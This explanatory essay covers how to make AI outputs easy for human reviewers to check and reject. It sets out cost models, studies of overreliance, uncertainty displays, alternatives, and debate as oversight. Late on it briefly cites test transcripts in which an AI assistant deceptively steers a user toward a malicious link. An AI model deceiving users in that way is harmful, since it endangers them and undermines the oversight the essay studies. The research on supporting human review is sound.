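# Designing AI outputs that human reviewers can cheaply and credibly reject

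## What it costs to reject an AI output

Human review is the usual safeguard on work that AI systems produce. A programmer approves or rejects a code change before it goes into a product, a radiologist signs or corrects a drafted reading, and an auditor passes a summary of a company's accounts or sends it back. This arrangement assumes that reviewers will reject wrong outputs, but they often approve them, and one explanation is that approving is easier. Researchers and designers have proposed four remedies: state how uncertain the answer is, show the reviewer alternatives, make the claims easy to check, or make the output easier to override.

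*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. Of those who answered, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

In a typical case adapted from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs code on its own) rewrites a retry loop, the code that tries a failed request again. The tests pass, and the change comes with a note that the new timing prevents overload. Suppose the change is still wrong because, after one rare kind of failure, two copies of the program both repeat the request and a customer pays twice.

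The reviewer can approve this change with a click. To stop it, they first have to notice that something may be off, though nothing on the screen points to it. They then have to establish the error, perhaps by writing a test that runs a fake clock through failure and recovery. After that, they have to explain the objection, make or wait for a fix, and maybe hold up a release. An objection doesn't always settle the matter at once, either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

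A *wrong acceptance* means accepting a wrong output, which the research literature mostly calls overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the term refers to behaviour, not to a feeling of trust, so someone who distrusts a system but approves its mistake has still overrelied. A *wrong rejection* (underreliance) means rejecting a correct output. *Checking cost* is the time and effort needed to find out whether an output is wrong. *Rejection cost* is the justification, correction, argument, delay or blame that a reviewer faces after finding an error.

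A rejection is *credible* when a third party can confirm its grounds without trusting the reviewer, for example by running a test that the retry loop fails. A reviewer who can only say "This looks fragile to me" hasn't given such grounds, even if the comment is true, and can expect a longer argument.

### A small decision model

One inequality can hold both costs. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the chance of error as the reviewer believes it to be, d the chance that a check finds an error that is there, L the loss from a wrong acceptance, r the rejection cost and c the checking cost. A reviewer who accepts without looking expects to lose p × L. A reviewer who checks pays c for certain, pays r if the check finds an error, and still suffers L if the check misses one. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that checking pays when

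p × d × (L − r) > c

In this example, one output in twenty is wrong (p = 0.05) and a check finds 60% of errors (d = 0.6). A wrong acceptance loses 100 minutes, a check takes 2 and a rejection takes 20. The left side is 0.05 × 0.6 × 80 = 2.4, which is more than 2, so the reviewer checks. If a rejection takes 40 minutes and nothing else changes, the left side falls to 1.8 and the reviewer stops checking.

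In the model, once rejecting an output takes more than about 33 minutes, people stop looking for errors, rather than finding them and not reporting them. The benefit of finding an error no longer justifies the effort of searching. Errors that get through review rise from 2% of outputs just below that threshold to 5% just above it, which is all the errors there were.

Real reviewers can also choose how long to check, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice. It derives an error rate below which checking isn't worth it. This threshold is the average time needed to find a defect, divided by the difference between the time a missed defect takes to clean up later and the time a found one takes to repair. If finding a defect takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and cleaning up after a miss takes 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. When the AI errs more often than that, a worker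 with accurate beliefs lets defects through at the threshold rate, regardless of the AI's exact error rate. Within that range, a better AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the rate of defects that get through. If repair takes 200 minutes instead of 10, the threshold rises to 1.25%, so more errors get through when rejecting an output takes longer, even among people who do check.

Each of the four remedies acts mainly on one term of the inequality. Starting from the case where checking had stopped paying (r = 40), a modest change in any of them restores it:

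| Remedy | Term | Change that makes checking pay again |
|---|---|---|
| State the uncertainty | p | from 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Show alternatives | d | from 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Make claims checkable | c | from 2 minutes to 1.5 |
| Make overriding easier | r | from 40 minutes to 30 |

The assignment is rough, since a source passage placed beside a claim lowers c and probably raises d as well. Stated uncertainty affects the reviewer's belief, p, and can raise or lower it. An error stated confidently lowers p where the reviewer should be looking. Lijo tested the effect of a false belief on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When its instructions put the error rate at a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when it had the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The test covered one AI system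 given explicit costs, and people may respond less sharply.

The rejection cost r matters only when it is a sizeable share of L. If a wrong acceptance lost the reviewer 600 minutes, doubling r from 20 to 40 would lower the gain from 17.4 to 16.8, which wouldn't change anyone's behaviour.

The model leaves out wrong rejections of good outputs. If checks led reviewers to reject 2% of good outputs, and each wrong rejection wasted 20 minutes, the average loss would be 0.38 minutes per output, nearly all of the 0.4-minute net gain in the first example. A remedy that only makes people more willing to reject outputs can therefore reduce wrong acceptances and still do harm overall, so researchers also measure how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones.

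It also assumes that accepting takes the least effort, which isn't true everywhere. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a proposed change has no effect until somebody merges it, so the easiest response is to ignore it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected changes written by agents and found that 228 of them (38%) had received no meaningful attention from a human reviewer. "This is a LOT to review", one maintainer complained about another change. Some of the neglected changes may have been good. When changes are hard to check, reviewers are pushed towards whichever response is the default.

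### When accepting unchecked is rational

None of this requires the reviewer to be lazy or gullible. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, prove the point for a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the case alone. A right final answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one brings a penalty β, and solving the case costs effort λ whether or not the answer comes out right. Comparing the expected payoffs, the person does best to accept whenever

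P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. Let the reward and the penalty be 50 each and the effort 10. The last term is then 0.1, and someone who would be right 85% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time. This person knows both figures and has miscalculated nothing. The gap closes only when effort is free, though it shrinks as the stakes grow.

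The λ in this formula combines two things that the inequality above separates, because the formula assumes that the only way to disagree with the AI is to redo the whole task. It leaves out a third option, checking the output with less work than redoing the task.

What is rational for the reviewer may still be bad for the employer. If a wrong acceptance loses the organisation 100 minutes but only 60 of them fall on the reviewer, the reviewer's gain from checking in the first example drops from 2.4 to 1.2, and the reviewer stops checking. Meanwhile, the reviewer usually bears the full rejection cost. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this gap between what workers and institutions stand to lose. Their formula for the value of checking has much the same form as the inequality here. It multiplies the chance of error, the chance of detecting it, and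 the value of a correction net of the cost of redoing the task, then subtracts the cost of the check. Tiny differences in how well people detect errors can determine whether they check at all. A more capable AI can even lower the quality of work from people who are poor at checking, because it makes them want to delegate the task before they can supervise it.

Huang and colleagues use one clinician from a chest X-ray dataset to show how real data would fit the model. This clinician matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's output. With the AI, the average time per case fell by about a third. The cost account predicts both the faster work and the lower accuracy, but the difference in accuracy amounts to only two of 38 cases, and the exercise illustrates the model without testing it.

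### Do people respond to these costs?

The main experimental support, which predates the formal models, comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Several earlier studies had found that showing people an AI's explanation did not make them less likely to accept its errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that this was because checking the explanation in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task. In a reading-comprehension task, for example, a prose explanation is one more text to read. If they were right, explanations should help when they make checking take much less effort than the task itself.

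In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, which suggested one of four possible exits and was right in 80% of cases. When the AI only named an exit, participants accepted wrong suggestions more often in 25 × 25 mazes than in 10 × 10 mazes. Highlighting the AI's proposed path made no detectable difference at either size, but it reduced wrong acceptances in 50 × 50 mazes, where tracing a route unaided is hard.

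A second study gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which readers had to map onto the maze step by step. Participants accepted more errors with the written path than with the highlighted one, and an exploratory comparison found no benefit from the written path over no explanation. In a third study, the highlighting turned blue from the point where the path went through a wall. Wrong acceptances fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version.

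In the fourth study, participants accepted fewer of the AI's errors when they could earn 50 cents for each correct maze than when they could earn one cent. In the fifth, people chose between lower pay for mazes with an explanation and higher pay for mazes without one. They were willing to give up more pay when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to read. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is largely a strategic choice, though people may make it without deliberating. The same account applies to cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept the AI's output, so that going along with it takes more effort.

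The results fit the inequality well on c and L. However, explanations helped more in these studies than they would in most real work, because a wrong answer in a maze always came with a path that visibly crossed a wall. An AI's rationale for a faulty retry loop may not contain such an obvious error. The studies also provide little evidence about the rejection cost, because participants who refused the AI's exit had to pick another one, but nobody asked them for reasons or was waiting on the result.

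People accepted AI advice less often when they could earn a bonus for answering correctly without it. Holstein and colleagues gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs with AI advice, under one of three pay schemes with the same maximum payout. The first group earned a reward for each correct answer. The second earned a smaller reward plus a fixed bonus for each image they classified correctly without taking the advice. The third could earn the bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low. People simply accepted the advice on 50.5% of images in the first group, 13.0% in the second and 19.9% in the third.

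Accuracy was similar across the three conditions, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Under the fixed bonus, people declined the advice and then entered the AI's answer as their own at a rate of 45.4%, compared with 17.3% without a bonus. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that humans classify better than the AI. However, it also made people less willing to take advice on images that the AI classifies better, and they completed fewer images. Paying people for independent effort therefore changes their behavior, but it is an imprecise way to get correct rejections.

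Effort doesn't explain everything, either. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for judging AI answers and found that participants relied more on the AI for synthesized answers when the supporting information was an explanation from a language model. They may have been avoiding the effort of checking. But the study also raises the possibility that participants leaned towards rejecting an answer when the supporting material was too thin to validate it, which would be the opposite of accepting an answer because it is hard to check.

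In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but participants still accepted wrong answers. Some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, which takes little effort but must have a d close to zero. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong, which fits the inequality only if warmth lowers p.

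## The case for stating uncertainty

Stated uncertainty is supposed to help people judge whether a chatbot's answer is right, which they can't tell from the chatbot's warm manner. The answer comes with an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong and, ideally, where.

The first reason to state uncertainty is that reviewers can't check everything. In the earlier example, where a rejection took 40 minutes, every output looked equally likely to be wrong (5%), and a check was worth slightly less than the 2 minutes it took, so the reviewer checked nothing.

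Now suppose the AI flags one output in six. The flagged outputs are wrong 20% of the time and the rest 2% of the time, so the overall error rate is still 5%. A check takes 2 minutes. It saves 7.2 minutes on average for a flagged output but only 0.72 for any other, so the reviewer checks only the flagged ones. These contain two thirds of the errors, and checking finds 60% of those errors, so the errors that get through fall from 5% of outputs to 3%. The average loss per output falls from 5 minutes to about 4.1. Requiring the reviewer to check everything would have raised it to 5.2.

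The same reasoning applies inside a single long output. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes reviewing AI-written code as a problem of allocating attention, since some parts of a large change need close reading and others are routine. Its tool, Spotlight, marks parts of a change with a category, a severity level and a reason to look. It prioritises problems that human reviewers tend to act on, such as correctness and security errors, over remarks about style. In the faulty retry loop, a mark on the lines that handle the rare failure would bring the reviewer close to finding the double payment.

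### Forms and sources of stated uncertainty

Uncertainty usually takes the form of a number, a verbal hedge or highlighted passages. A number is the easiest to use in a calculation. In the example, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above about 5.6%. But people interpret these numbers differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between these meanings during their interview.

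Hedges sound more natural, but small changes in their wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In an early test with trivia questions, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% when it began "I'm pretty certain it's". A Microsoft design guide includes a form that combines words with a number, "I am 60% confident that…", and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire. Highlighting a word shows the reader where to look, but not what might be wrong with it.

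Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, sort methods for estimating a model's uncertainty into three groups. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each, so a developer can check how probable the chosen words were. A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, or ask it the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If seven answers out of ten match, the score might be 0.7. Asking repeatedly takes more computing, and it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

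A useful flag needs both calibration and spread, whatever its source. Calibration means that outputs with a stated 20% chance of error are wrong about 20% of the time. Spread means that different outputs get different numbers. An AI that put a 5% chance of error on every output in the example would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because the reviewer would go back to checking nothing. Spread without calibration can mislead. If the unflagged outputs were actually wrong 8% of the time, checking one would be worth about 2.9 minutes, but a reviewer who believed the stated 2% would skip it.

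Calibration is the easier of the two to repair. For a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky sorted scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o for about 42,000 statements into 200 bins, then replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. Anyone with a record of past scores and outcomes can do the same, and developers can also train models to state better-calibrated confidence. But relabelling can't separate right outputs from wrong ones that got the same raw score.

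The way a developer asks for a model's confidence can eliminate the spread in its scores. Agarwal and colleagues classified 73.3% of statements correctly using GPT-4o's token probabilities, but 67.5% when they asked the same model to state a probability. Calling every statement true would have scored about 66%. The stated probabilities often looked rounded. Token probabilities are not readily available from newer reasoning models, so developers may have to rely on stated ones. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that uncertainty remains harder to compute reliably for language models than for earlier predictive systems.

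### What people did with hedges and highlights

The most encouraging result for hedges came in 2023, with the chatbots of that time. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer unaided. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. For one of these groups, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…".

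| | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 64.7% |

The hedges reduced wrong acceptances without an obvious increase in wrong rejections, though people who saw them still caught fewer errors than those who never saw the AI's answer. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…") had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. The analysis that separated correct from incorrect AI answers was exploratory.

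Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. People who saw first-person hedges still reported searching the internet themselves more often for hedged answers (34.1%) than for the others (23.0%). Yet most of the gain in accuracy didn't depend on a hedge being present. When the AI was wrong, this group was correct 52.0% of the time if the answer was hedged and 43.6% if it wasn't, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

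That looks more like a general warning about the system than the flags in the example. A general warning does little harm when half of the answers are wrong, but with one wrong output in twenty, most of the extra caution would apply to good outputs. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with average ratings falling from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

Highlights can show reviewers where errors are likely to be, depending on what the highlights measure. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of highlight in code. (Vasconcelos also led the maze studies.) Thirty programmers at a large technology company had ten minutes to repair each of three pieces of faulty code from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. One version of the tool highlighted the tokens to which Codex had assigned the lowest probability,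 another highlighted the tokens that programmers were most likely to change, and a third highlighted nothing.

The highlights of improbable tokens and the highlights of predicted edits covered almost the same number of characters but fell in different places. An improbable token is often one of many acceptable choices. For example, a new variable can have a dozen good names, which makes any one of them improbable. A model can also write a wrong line with high probability. To predict edits, the researchers had earlier programmers correct the same code and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed.

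Programmers took 8.61 minutes on average with edit-based highlights, 9.58 with probability-based ones and 9.28 with none. Only the difference in time between the two kinds of highlight was statistically clear. Their code passed 50.0% of the tests with edit-based highlights, 30.0% with probability-based ones and 38.3% with none, but with 30 people those differences could be chance. The evidence for an effect on attention is stronger. Programmers left 35.3% of the tokens with edit-based highlights unchanged, compared with 53.5% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. Highlighting improbable tokens made little difference, with 73.9% left unchanged when highlighted and 76.8% when not. One participant called the probability-based highlights "noise" and ignored them.

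The edit-based highlights had a big advantage, though, because they came from people who had already fixed the same code. A working tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has fixed yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training on records of how programmers edit AI suggestions, and Spotlight similarly focuses on problems that reviewers act on.

Even these near-ideal highlights may have narrowed people's search. In one task, deleting the only highlighted character made the code pass every supplied test, but the code still failed on a rare input. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights submitted that incomplete fix, as did two of the eleven without highlights. The highlights may therefore not have caused the mistake, but the programmers who made it with highlights submitted sooner than those who made it without them.

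Participants also disliked the idea of a single score for a whole piece of code. One pointed out that they would still have to debug the code if it wasn't 100% correct. In the inequality, a score changes p but not d. In earlier research, confidence scores calibrated people's trust without improving their decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) attributes this to people being unable to tell right outputs from wrong ones when the scores were similar. A low score also doesn't make a rejection credible. Four out of five flagged outputs in the example are correct, so a reviewer who sends one back because "the AI wasn't sure" will usually be wrong.

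Newer trials offer less support for stating uncertainty than the 2023 hedging result did. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

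Shading the words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Scores for each step, shown as a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, made people check less. They opened the supplied links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest in the group that saw no uncertainty.

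The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. Their judgement was roughly as accurate as the checking it replaced, which is consistent with that explanation. But the scores came from the same model that had written the answers, and models are often confident when they are wrong. Relying on those scores is similar to what some people did in *The Decision to Verify*, when they checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

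In the largest recent trial, confidence labels had small effects. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some answers were right and others wrong, and in most groups the answer was labeled with high or low confidence, regardless of whether it was right. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and of low-confidence ones at 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about as much difference to the ratings as the arbitrary label did. However, participants only rated a screenshot, and they didn't have to act on the answer or have a chance to look anything up.

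### Confidence as a reason not to look

When an AI flags some outputs as uncertain, reviewers also draw conclusions about the outputs it doesn't flag. In the example, the reviewer saves time by ignoring the five in six outputs without flags, which contain a third of the errors. This is fine as long as the stated 2% error rate for those outputs is right. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed went further and took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked: "So I wouldn't need to do that".

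Agarwal and colleagues measured this response under conditions that should have favoured stated confidence. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true, and the researchers had told them it was calibrated. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, plus a chance at a larger prize that rose with their accuracy.

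People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. This isn't a mistake by itself, since a reviewer following the inequality would also spend less time when the AI was confident.

People still overruled the AI too often, even though they had looked less. When the AI put the probability of truth below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by agreeing with it. In a second experiment, for example, they were right about 78% of the time when they saw a probability of 0.81, but agreeing would have made them right 81% of the time. Their own judgment did help on uncertain statements. At a probability of 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin.

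Wrong rejections caused the main loss here, although going along with a confident AI was also a problem. People made these rejections more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements that people called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while making people weigh the AI's number properly would add only 0.1.

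People's reduced effort did modest harm. Their own information became noticeably worse only on statements that the AI confidently judged false, where the chance of reaching a correct verdict from that information alone fell by 2.7 points. Across all statements, it fell by 0.1 points. Withholding the AI's number to keep people alert would therefore have done more harm than good in this task, although other fact-checking experiments have hidden the AI's confidence and shown people evidence instead.

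### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Perhaps the fault lies less in the stated confidence than in who receives which cases. If people add nothing when the AI is confident and quite a lot when it isn't, the confidence score could decide what reaches a person at all. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in September 2024 with a new group of participants, who worked under five arrangements:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
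|---|---|---|
| People, on every statement | No AI assessment | 68.9% |
| People, on every statement | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, on every statement | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No individual AI assessment | 74.7% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and giving people the rest beat both the AI alone and people who saw its probability on every statement. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases made almost no difference, so stated uncertainty was useful mainly for sorting the cases. When people had to make every decision, showing the probability still helped, and a three-level signal worked as well as an exact percentage.

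The split gives people less to do as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, and web access. Sol classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. People would receive 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% in the experiment's original split, and the accuracy gain over leaving everything to the AI would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people instead decided every case after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people respond to a given probability as they did in 2024. Sol may also have made fewer errors than its score suggests, because 12 of 20 sampled disagreements between Sol and the official labels came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

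If the AI decides the cases it is confident about, nobody checks those cases for errors. That was acceptable in an experiment where every mistake counted the same. It is less attractive for code that handles payments, where the loss from a wrong acceptance can be many times larger than in the example. If L were 1,000 minutes instead of 100, checking an unflagged output with a 2% chance of error would be worth 11.5 minutes and would still take only 2 minutes.

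## The case for showing alternatives and objections

A reviewer who decides to check payment code still has to work out what could be wrong with it. If the AI shows only one version of the faulty retry loop, the reviewer has to imagine a rare failure in which two copies of the program repeat the same request. Suppose the AI also offered a second version, which gives each payment its own number so that the payment company can ignore duplicates. The reviewer could then start with the easier question of why only one version numbers the payments.

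A reviewer who rejects the first answer can also use the second version to replace it. With only one answer, the reviewer has to produce a correction, which often takes up much of the time needed to reject. In the earlier example, checking was no longer worthwhile when a rejection took 40 minutes. If showing a second version raises the chance of finding an error from 0.6 to 0.7 and cuts the rejection time to 30 minutes, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.7 × 70 = 2.45 minutes and takes 2, so it is worthwhile again. But if comparing the versions adds half a minute, the check takes longer than it is worth, and the reviewer goes back to approving without looking.

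Alternatives and objections come in four main forms, which might look like this for the retry loop:

| Form | What the reviewer might see |
|---|---|
| Several candidate answers | The original loop beside the version with numbered payments |
| Arguments on both sides | A case that the loop is safe and a case that it isn't |
| Listed assumptions | "Only one copy of the program retries each request" |
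| A critic's list of flaws | "If one copy fails after sending a payment, another may send it again" |

Showing two candidate answers helps when they differ at the point of the error, but a model that has misunderstood the problem can make the same mistake in both. When a model generates arguments for both sides, one of them has to be wrong, and the reviewer must work out which. A list of assumptions is most useful to a reviewer who has information that the AI lacks. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company runs several copies of the program could reject the loop at once. Researchers have tested an agent interface that lists assumptions, and the later discussion of code review covers that test. A critic, usually a second model, points to a specific flaw, which gives the reviewer grounds for a credible rejection if the flaw is real.

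### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) makes the most developed argument for this approach. It proposes that AI tools for important decisions should usually stop recommending answers. Miller describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but Miller argues that most AI tools behave like Bluster.

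Miller calls the alternative *evaluative AI* and illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely, without ranking them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can look at the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin-cancer images.

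An ordinary explanation of why the AI chose A over B gives only reasons for A and against B, so Miller regards it as persuasion. An evaluative tool also shows the evidence against A and for B. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that one good objection may help a reviewer more than a long list of options.

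Withholding a recommendation also keeps the reviewer from approving a wrong one with a click, but it leaves the reviewer with more work. Miller doubts that evaluative tools will reduce mental effort, and intends them for infrequent decisions with substantial stakes and enough time to explore. People who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations, whatever they say about Prudence. Someone who approves dozens of code changes a day would probably prefer them.

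Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal on 302 people, who judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. For each feature of a house, the tool calculated a *weight of evidence*:

weight = log [P(feature | price level) / P(feature | any other price level)]

For example, if 60% of expensive houses have a certain feature and 20% of other houses do, the feature's weight for "high" is log 3, or about 1.1. A negative weight counts against that price level. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price levels. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

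| | AI's answer and its evidence | Evidence only, for the AI's answer | Evidence for all three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the answer alone reduced wrong acceptances by about 20 points. Also showing the alternatives hardly changed that figure, but it prevented many of the wrong rejections that came with hiding the answer. It also took no more time, despite Miller's worry about effort.

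Compared with an ordinary recommendation, the full display still raised the rate of wrong rejections by 6.6 percentage points. The display is worthwhile despite this when the AI is wrong half of the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong once in twenty, the display would prevent about one wrong acceptance per 100 houses and cause about six wrong rejections. If both errors count equally, the display would prevent as many errors as it caused at an AI error rate of about 24%.

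### Arguments on both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar trade-off with that year's ChatGPT. They asked 80 people, in groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. Others saw a *contrastive explanation*, in which ChatGPT argued both that the claim was true and that it was false.

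When ChatGPT's verdict on a claim was wrong, people who saw only that verdict were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help. Showing people arguments for and against the claim raised accuracy to 56%. But when ChatGPT's verdict was right, showing both arguments lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so the gain on claims it got wrong added less than 5 points to overall accuracy, while the loss on claims it got right subtracted about 11. People who read Wikipedia passages instead of AI arguments did about as well as those who saw both arguments on claims ChatGPT got wrong (54%) and somewhat better on claims it got right (79%), but the passages took longer to read than a single explanation.

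ChatGPT could argue well for false claims. It cited Wikipedia both when it argued that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins and when it argued, correctly, that he ranked fifth. A reader who saw only the two arguments couldn't tell which one was faithful to the source.

In a longer exchange, the opposing side could have demanded the exact passage. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this kind of exchange, called *debate*, in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person judges. Si and colleagues compare their design to a single-turn debate. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that earlier experiments had shown promise for debate, and that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.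 However, those experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. A code reviewer can read the code, so a debate would have to add something to what the reviewer learns from reading it.

### Two answers instead of one

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested showing people candidate answers on a much wider range of questions. The 1,886 questions came from nine existing datasets and included science problems, long reading passages, factual searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, was least confident and showed 46 people its two most likely answers to each, with a brief explanation of both.

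On the 122 questions that Xu and colleagues used for the final comparison, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with the two answers. The AI alone scored 37.7%. That makes the display look like a success, but nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions that the AI had answered correctly:

| | No help | Two answers shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
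| AI was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

The 5.3-point difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.213). When the AI was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61.0% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of the cases where they adopted it and 28.9% of the cases where they rejected it. So showing the two answers helped people accept good answers but didn't clearly help them reject bad ones, which reviewers need to do.

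The experiment also had no group that saw only one answer, so it can't show what the second answer added. People might have gained as much from seeing only the AI's preferred answer, or they might have accepted even more of its errors.

Xu and colleagues read through individual questions and found that the suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long text. On tedious problems, such as working through deeply nested true-or-false expressions, people could accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the careful work they would otherwise have done. This fits the results of the maze studies.

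Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller tasks and asking people only about the ones where the AI was unsure. This helped with questions that required several separate facts. It failed on every deception question because the AI created tasks about the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one case, an assistant was steering someone towards a malicious link during a chat about gardening, and all the tasks were about gardening.

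The benefit was small across the full set of questions, too. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and no combination of people and AI did better than 69.3%. Only 8.9% of questions were ones that most people got right and the AI got wrong, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that shows alternatives only when the AI is unsure would therefore miss many of the errors that people could have caught.

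### Critics that list flaws

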